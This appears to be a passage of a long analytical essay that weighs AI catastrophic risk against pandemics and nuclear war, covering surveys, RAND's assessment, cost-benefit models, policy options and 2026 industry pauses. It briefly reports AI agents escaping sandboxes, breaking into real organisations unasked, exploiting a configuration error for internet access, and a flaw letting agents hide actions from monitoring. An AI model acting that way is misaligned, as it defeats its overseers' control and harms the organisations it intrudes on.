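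The Forum also asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and AI came eighth, compared with 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The different questions partly explain this. For 2026, each respondent chose one risk, and 4%, or about 50 people, chose AI. A small, very worried group can raise a risk's position in that kind of ranking, but it has little effect on an average of 1,300 ratings.

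Severity ratings are also different from probabilities. One respondent might give AI a high rating because she is almost certain it will put many people out of work, while another might give it the same rating because he sees a small chance it will kill everyone. Both ratings count the same in the average, so there is no way to turn fifth place into a percentage and compare it with Ord's one in ten.

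The category is also very broad. It covers harm, intended or not, that advances in AI cause to people, businesses, ecosystems and economies, so it includes unfair hiring software as well as superintelligence. Disinformation and cyberattacks have their own categories, although AI contributes to both. We therefore can't tell from the survey how much of AI's fifth place comes from fear of superintelligence, or whether the people who ranked it 30th had considered superintelligence at all.

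The Forum's two-year ranking puts infectious diseases 27th, only three places above AI. Yet the UK government gives a new pandemic its highest impact score and a chance of up to one in four within five years. Few people would conclude from the Forum's survey that governments can safely ignore pandemics, and it is no better a reason to ignore AI.

### Why RAND didn't rely on probabilities

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring the government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked a RAND centre to do the research. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

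Besides deaths, RAND considered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings. The loss of capabilities is particularly important for AI, because a takeover that killed few people could still be one of the worst outcomes on RAND's list. The 2022 tournament left out such takeovers.

They could give good estimates for some of the dangers. An object about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in ten million years, so the chance in the next 30 years is about three in a million. A supervolcano erupts somewhere about once in 15,000 years, so the chance over the same period is about 0.2%. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. For AI, they gave no estimate of their own and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain".

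There are two main reasons the assessment isn't based on probabilities. The first is a lack of evidence. AI is new, and supervolcanoes have erupted only rarely and long ago. Asking experts for numbers doesn't solve this, because experts also need evidence to base their numbers on.

The other reason was that the six dangers come from very different processes. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, but whether a nuclear war starts depends on decisions that a few people may make in an hour. Putting percentages for both in one column would suggest they were equally reliable. It would also hide how each disaster could develop and where somebody might stop it, which is what a government most needs to know.

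This is a good argument for showing the evidence behind a number, but a weaker one for omitting numbers. A government still has to divide its money among the six dangers. If nobody states a probability, each official will probably assume one privately, and others can't question it. A range with a frank note about its quality would avoid most of the false precision that worried Willis and colleagues.

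Their approach helps explain why emergency planners find AI so difficult. For every danger, they looked for ways to make a disaster less likely, interrupt it, limit the damage and recover afterwards. For AI, they suggested building safer systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and retaining the ability to undo changes, but they wrote that the recovery category didn't apply because the routes to disaster were too uncertain. A register written mainly to help people respond and recover will be of little use for a danger like that.

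Willis and colleagues also wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over within 30 years, and they described such scenarios as thought exercises. Sceptics can fairly quote this, but it is thinly supported. The two works Willis and colleagues cite for the claim are about AI consciousness and whether new abilities in language models really appear suddenly. An AI wouldn't need to be conscious to take control, and it could become dangerous gradually.

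The statement also dates from 2024. Since then, METR has measured AI agents completing much longer tasks, AI has apparently sped up research at Anthropic, and agents have broken into real organisations without anyone asking them to. These developments make it harder to justify confidence that a takeover won't happen by 2054, though they don't show that one will.

### Fear, numbness and things that have never happened

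Psychology also affects these rankings. James Hammitt, a Harvard economist who studies risk, has pointed out that people tend to fear unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones. Driving kills people every day without causing much alarm, while a new disease can frighten a whole country after a few deaths.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people judge a technology by much more than the number of deaths it is likely to cause. They called one group of qualities dread: people feel that they can't control the danger, that they never agreed to it, and that it could kill on a global scale and threaten future generations. Another group concerns how unknown the danger is. People may be unable to observe it, its effects may be delayed, and scientists may not understand it well.

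Superintelligence has nearly all of these qualities. Someone who fears it more than influenza therefore has reason to be a little suspicious of that fear, which would probably be just as strong if the risk were a tenth as large. Dread seems to matter more than the other group of qualities. Willis and colleagues conclude from this research that people see the greatest risk, and call most strongly for regulation, when they dread a danger and also think it is well understood.

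None of this shows that the danger is small. Nuclear war scores very high on dread, and people are right to fear it. The reasons people are afraid can explain how strong their fear is, but we can judge whether it is excessive only from evidence about the danger.

Slovic also describes an effect in the other direction, psychic numbing, in which each further increase in the number of victims moves people less. If concern grew by the same amount every time the number of deaths was multiplied by ten, the difference between one death and ten would feel as large as the difference between 800 million deaths and eight billion. A scale that stops at 5 has a similar effect, because a disaster that already scores 5 can't score higher, however much worse it gets.

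People also tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. Several changes in the 2026 edition of the UK register followed recent events. Officials added an entry on digital failures after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and another on cyberattacks against water systems after reports of such attacks. They also revised their work on power cuts after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. UK Government guidance calls COVID-19 the most significant risk to have occurred in recent years, and planning for the next pandemic is now a priority.

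Learning from past events works well for dangers that first appear on a small scale. Engineers can study a blackout and strengthen the grid, for example. The break-ins of summer 2026 could be useful in the same way, because the companies regained control and outsiders investigated them. But we can infer very little from decades without a superintelligence disaster, because nobody has built a superintelligence. And if the first serious failure were permanent, nobody could correct the register afterwards.

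## Where should the next unit of effort go?

A funder can sometimes save more lives by spending the next million dollars on a smaller risk than on the largest one. Suppose one danger kills 1,000 people a year on average and another kills 100, and a million dollars would cut the larger toll by 0.1% or the smaller one by 5%. Spending it on the larger danger would save one life a year, and spending it on the smaller would save five. The money might save more lives there because hardly anyone has done the cheap and obvious work on the smaller danger yet.

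### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who want to compare very different problems often split the value of extra effort into three ratios:

importance = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in effort

neglectedness = proportional increase in effort / extra person

When we multiply the factors, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. If n people already work on a problem, one more raises the total effort by a fraction of 1/n, so an extra person makes a bigger difference where few people are working.

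The career advice charity 80,000 Hours uses these criteria and ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing problems in the world. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important of these challenges. A 2025 analysis counted only 1,100, but it left out organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety. The World Health Organization, by comparison, has more than 8,000 employees. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has about 2,500.

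These figures are crude stand-ins for the effort going into each risk. Most WHO staff don't work on engineered pandemics, and many of the people who work on them have other employers. The atomic agency also promotes civil nuclear power, and its head count leaves out diplomats who negotiate arms treaties. Still, the figures are enough to show how the method works. The table uses 3,000 people for AI, 8,000 for engineered pandemics and 2,500 for nuclear war, and assumes that all three problems are equally tractable. It measures importance by the chance of disaster and sets the value of an extra person working on AI at 1.

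| Source of the probabilities | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, death of a tenth of humanity | 1 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction | 1 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Toby Ord, existential catastrophe | 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

If the aim is to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity, the extra person should work on nuclear war, unless work on AI is at least 2.3 times as tractable. If the aim is to prevent extinction, they should work on AI, unless work on nuclear war is more than four times as tractable. For pandemic work to take priority over AI, it would have to be eight times as tractable on Ord's figures, and about a hundred times as tractable on the superforecasters' extinction forecasts.

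An eightfold difference is believable, though a hundredfold difference is much harder to defend. Biologists already know several ways to make an engineered pandemic harder to start, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which is partly why Sotos wanted biosecurity to come first. But nobody has a tested method for keeping a superintelligence under control.

The ranking also depends on the head counts. If 1,100 people work on AI instead of 3,000, AI moves ahead of nuclear war in the top row. The 80,000 Hours total includes people who work on the risks of AI-assisted bioweapons and of small groups seizing power with AI, so the number working on loss of control must be smaller.

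The method is therefore more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it. Someone who ranks AI below pandemics can accept most of Ord's probabilities if they can explain why biosecurity work is so much easier to do well.

### The case for acting early

Governments are slow to act on new risks. 80,000 Hours notes that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, which helps set the pace of AI development that governments have to keep up with. If a treaty or an inspection regime takes ten years to build, a government that wants one by 2036 has to start now, even if it thinks superintelligence will probably arrive later.

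This argument is stronger when the harm would be irreversible. Preparing too early wastes some money, but a government can't correct the mistake if it prepares too late for a permanent loss of control. 80,000 Hours thinks even a 10% chance of a very fast transformation would justify preparing for it.

AI also differs from the other two dangers in how much money goes into making it more powerful. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that investors don't put tens of billions of dollars into superviruses and nobody pays supervirus engineers millions a year. Private companies don't compete to build bigger nuclear weapons either.

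This is a good reason to expect the danger from AI to grow faster than the danger from other technologies, but a weaker reason to think extra safety work will succeed, since a small safety team has to keep up with a very large industry. Some of the investment does improve safety, because customers don't want agents that break into other people's computers.

Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars implies that the problem is too remote to deserve anyone's time. Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. He added that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would say it was too soon to start work.

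Russell has the stronger argument here, because companies are deliberately trying to build superintelligence and nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars. But the asteroid in his analogy has a known path and arrival date. Engineers who know its size and speed can start designing a way to deflect it, while AI researchers in 2015 didn't know what kind of system they would have to control.

### The case for waiting

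Early work can prepare for a different kind of AI from the one that gets built. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, people who worried about AI mostly imagined a system that someone gives an explicit goal. The leading systems turned out to be language models, which learn from human writing and can discuss what their developers probably meant. Some older ideas, including instrumental convergence, carried over, but schemes for writing down the perfect goal now look much less useful.

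Later researchers also have better evidence. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then ruled the impact out by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses this example to define a speculative risk as one that might turn out to be zero when people learn more. It counts catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war. For a speculative risk, it makes sense to fund research before precautions. But some of the most useful evidence about AI comes from building more capable systems, which could itself increase the risk.

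Tools improve as well. In autumn 2026 OpenAI ran a test that nobody could have run in 2016, having teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression program.

Suppose a researcher can start now or wait until people know what kind of system they are dealing with, when the research would be worth twice as much. Let q be the chance that superintelligence arrives before anyone can do that later research. If starting now is worth 1, waiting is worth 2(1 − q). A single researcher should therefore wait unless q is above one half, which is more than most forecasters would give for the next ten years.

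But this treats every year of research as equally valuable. If everybody waited and superintelligence came early, nobody would have prepared, and even clumsy research done beforehand would have been very valuable. It makes sense for some people to start now and others to wait, depending on the work. Training researchers, building government expertise and negotiating with other countries are worth starting now because they take years and depend little on how the system works. Developing a safety method for one particular design can wait until that design exists.

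The argument for waiting is also weaker than it was in 2014, because researchers can now study agents that conceal messages, escape from sandboxes and attack real companies. These agents may not be the systems that matter most, but they are close enough to those systems that work on them is unlikely to be wasted.

### Do vast stakes settle the matter?

Some people would skip all these comparisons because human extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, perhaps trillions of people. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 trillion people could live in the future. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 million lives in expectation, and almost nothing else a charity does could save as many.

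But the same reasoning works for nearly any story with a large enough number in it. A stranger asks you for ten dollars and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. You think there is only one chance in a billion that he can do it, but that still comes to an expected thousand lives saved for ten dollars. If you put the chance lower, he can promise more lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people conclude that something is wrong with the method, even if they can't say exactly what.

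AI risk as a whole isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people buy insurance against less likely events.

One donor has a tiny effect, but so does one vote or one smoke alarm. The argument becomes a Pascal's mugging when somebody claims that a particular grant cuts the risk by one part in a trillion and then multiplies by all future generations. No evidence could distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion. The evidence might not even show that the grant lowers the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some policies meant to reduce the danger would increase it.

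Shulman and Thornley raise a political objection in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that if the far future counts for that much, governments should reduce the risk of extinction even when this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and that democratic governments can't base their policies on that principle.

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the sum itself in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each century carries the same chance r of extinction. Humanity then has, on average, 1/r centuries ahead of it if it gets through this one. Lowering this century's risk by an amount d is worth

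d × v / r.

The larger the background risk r, the less a given cut in this century's risk is worth. If r is 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a century of human life. If r is 20%, the same cut is worth a two-hundredth of that, because something else will probably kill everyone soon anyway. Some people say both that the risks are very high and that preventing one of them has astronomical value, but the first claim weakens the second.

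The usual reply is that the danger won't last. If this century is unusually risky and later ones carry a risk of only 0.1%, the cut is again worth a full century. But then the argument for vast stakes depends on a forecast about the safety of distant centuries, which is very hard to check. Thorstad's argument is weak if we count only people alive today, because someone with a 20% chance of dying in some other disaster still has an 80% chance of benefiting from protection against this one.

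### Counting only people now alive

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) leaves future generations out of its main calculation. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

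How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's simplest formula,

s / (1 − s) = e × δ × V,

where s is the share of income to spend, δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. He takes 0.01 for e, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which gives 1.8% of GDP.

His full model assumes a single danger that strikes after ten years, with a 1% chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The table shows his baseline result and how it changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

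| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger strikes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

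These figures look too high by Jones's own numbers. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $100,000 per percentage point, that cut is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person for a benefit of about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the model, which counts income in ten-year blocks but values a life in single years of consumption. This makes lives look ten times too valuable compared with the spending. With consistent units, even the first dollar in the baseline would return only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

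The simple formula holds up better. If the spending lasts ten years, its 1.8% of GDP becomes about 0.18% a year, or roughly $50 billion in the United States. But that result depends on an effectiveness value of 0.01, which Jones calls plausible but doesn't derive from evidence. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

We can calculate how effective the spending would have to be without guessing how effective it will be. At $10 million per life, a $10 billion programme has to save 1,000 lives in expectation to pay for itself. Among 340 million Americans, that means lowering each person's risk of death by 1 in 340,000. If the risk from AI over the next decade is 1%, the programme has to remove only 1/3,400 of that risk. If the risk is 0.05%, roughly the superforecasters' figure spread evenly over time, it has to remove 1/170.

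Those requirements are modest, and they leave out everyone outside the United States. So spending billions on AI risk is justified even without counting future generations or assuming a high risk. Spending trillions is justified on those terms only if somebody can show that the money would work. Jones still says in the abstract of the published chapter that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Over ten years that would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would have to cut a 1% risk to about 0.915% to be worthwhile.

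Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, including nuclear war and pandemics. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on prevention. If they are right, a government has less need than a single donor to rank the three dangers, because it can afford to do more about all of them.

### Which policies survive a mistake?

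Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all calculations of this kind. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. They would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong.

The table applies that test to four policies.

| Policy | If superintelligence is distant or harmless | If it is near and dangerous |
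|---|---|---|
| Strengthen hospitals, power grids and laboratory controls | Protects against criminals and terrorists | Gives a hostile AI fewer openings, but may not stop it |
| Require incident reports and protect whistleblowers | Costs companies a little and improves ordinary products | Gives earlier warning |
| Release powerful models openly | Spreads the benefits and equips defenders | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
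| License or slow the training of powerful models | Delays benefits and concentrates power in a few companies | Buys time |

The policies in the top two rows do some good either way. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies and hope both camps can agree on them. The bottom two conflict, and a compromise between them may satisfy nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor favour cautious support for open models for now, while staying ready to change course.

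The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* opposes what it calls nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the need for enriched uranium makes bombs easier to control. The paper argues that AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that tried to enforce limits anyway would have to keep extending them, first to open models, then to research, and perhaps to the movement of researchers.

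They also point to past overreach by the US government, which once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Online banking later came to depend on encryption.

Their argument is strongest when the threat is criminals and terrorists, who can use whatever model is available. If restriction delays them by only a few months, hospitals should use those months to secure their computers. The argument is weaker when the threat is loss of control, which could begin with the most advanced system inside the company that built it. Slowing the leading companies doesn't require keeping anything secret. The companies behind them might catch up, but until they did, nobody would have the more dangerous system.

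Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience is also hard to achieve. It needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of this. Restricting half a dozen companies takes far fewer decisions. That may explain why politicians find restriction tempting, and it is a fair argument for restriction if resilience never gets past planning.

Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI still accept much of their policy advice. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI as a mere tool deeply wrong but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences have to keep pace as attackers get stronger. A policy that appeals to people with such different forecasts is a good use of the next dollar, especially for a funder who doesn't know which forecast to believe.

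### What companies and governments did in 2026

Until 2026 a slowdown was mostly something campaigners asked for. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

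OpenAI used those days to test and repair its defences. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, separately reported several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

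Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for the industry to slow down. Altman agreed and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

President Trump, by contrast, said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

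The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is a good one.

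Amodei went further on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable.

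Amodei wants Congress to turn such steps into law. He proposes risk assessments before training, mandatory testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. He also wants a "speed limit" to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

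Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that OpenAI would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would give regulators a number to work with, but like any single scale of intelligence, perplexity doesn't show how far a model exceeds people at specific skills such as science or persuasion.

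The delays were short. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling and 11 days is less than a tenth. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeals to slow down with METR's finding that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier.

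Outsiders can't easily confirm the longer delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, and it released new products on 9 November. The author accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

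Paying independent people to check such claims would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. It would be useful whether the companies are exaggerating or underestimating the danger, and it would give Congress better evidence for deciding whether a legal speed limit is worth its drawbacks.

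## Does concern about superintelligence crowd out present harms?

AI can hurt people without being superintelligent. Dutch tax officials used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Police can use facial recognition to track protesters, and scammers can clone a relative's voice. Many people who work on such harms object to talk of superintelligence because they think it takes attention that these problems need.

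### What the argument assumes

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make this argument most fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments must get less attention. They would continue some research on extinction but would not rank it with pandemics and nuclear war.

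The argument has four premises: attention and lawmaking time are limited, talk of superintelligence uses some of both, present harms get less as a result, and present harms matter more.

Both premises are true. Rishi Sunak convened an international summit largely about extreme risks in 2023, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, in 2024. In 2026, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading laboratories and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

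The third premise doesn't follow from the first two, because the total amount of attention that AI gets can change. If talk of superintelligence takes a share s of it, present harms are no worse off than before as long as the total has grown by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − s).

If s is 20%, for example, the total has to grow by 25%. The extra attention might come from subjects unrelated to AI, but whether it does is an empirical question.

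The fourth premise depends on how likely the larger danger is. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, so for them almost any public attention to it is too much. Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10% within a decade, could agree that present harms are losing attention but think the shift is justified. Calling the concern a distraction therefore assumes that the danger is unlikely, which is the main point in dispute.

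*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North worry about future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now, and it mentions past misinformation campaigns in Kenya. This is a good reason to ask more people what worries them when setting the agenda, but it doesn't lower the chance of extinction, which would also kill everyone in Kenya.

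Richards and colleagues also say that prioritising existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but that the converse is not true. Finite attention can't explain this asymmetry, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on loss of control. They need the further premise that work on present harms also protects against existential risk.

Some work on AI's present harms probably also reduces existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country that can no longer agree on basic facts would find it harder to manage a nuclear crisis or an AI that had escaped control. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that removing bias and abuse from a training dataset might do nothing about existential risk. Research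 on superintelligence could also reduce present harms, since methods for detecting a deceptive superintelligence could help catch a chatbot that manipulates its users today.

### Do the laboratories gain from the talk?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of the distraction argument in which companies play a larger part. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist.

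Critics made much the same charges in 2025 and 2026. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it should be checking. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complained about the coverage of Coxon's resignation. She said journalists treated people from the industry as the experts, whether they were enthusiastic or terrified, and ignored the industry's critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

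Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction causes these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the talk of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they mostly played down the dangers.

US Senate hearings support that last point. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But Leach also cites research on more than 15 Senate hearings between 2015 and 2020, where technology executives repeatedly presented privacy as each user's own choice. The industry therefore already had a privileged place in Washington well before extinction became a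 common subject there.

Companies can also gain from the opposite message. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A Google vice president co-wrote the Noema essay. Brookings, which wants policymakers to put present harms first, discloses that Meta is a general donor and says that donations don't influence its findings. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. These interests aren't a reason to accept or reject either position.

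The charge is more convincing when it is about how particular companies behave. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of harm. But a company could easily welcome vague talk about the distant future while discouraging staff from reporting specific faults to regulators.

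### What alarming headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test of the argument. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

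The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

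One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed that correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance alone. The third study was larger and found a rise of 0.11 points. Its reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study. A small distraction effect remains possible, but these experiments give little reason to believe in a large one.

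It also seems unlikely that the researchers wanted to help the people who warn about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called such warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

The experiments have limits. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose among them. The study measured the effect of reading five headlines, not years of coverage. Everyone in it, including the control group, had also lived through the warnings of 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

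### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

News coverage gives the crowding-out argument little support, at least up to late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%. Even if each article mentioning existential risks had replaced one about a present harm, that would amount to about one in 14 of the articles studied.

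Allaham and colleagues could use only free English-language articles, and they used a language model to sort them. A companion paper on six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), also found that social, economic and environmental risks got the most coverage. But it drew on the same news database for the same period, so it adds little independent evidence.

Neither study covers September 2026. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that month and that this seems to happen at least once a year. The impression is plausible, but Sinha doesn't measure how much attention other subjects lost.

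Researchers also still worry about risks other than superintelligence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that most worried them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The five-year limit favours present harms, but the experts spread their concern widely.

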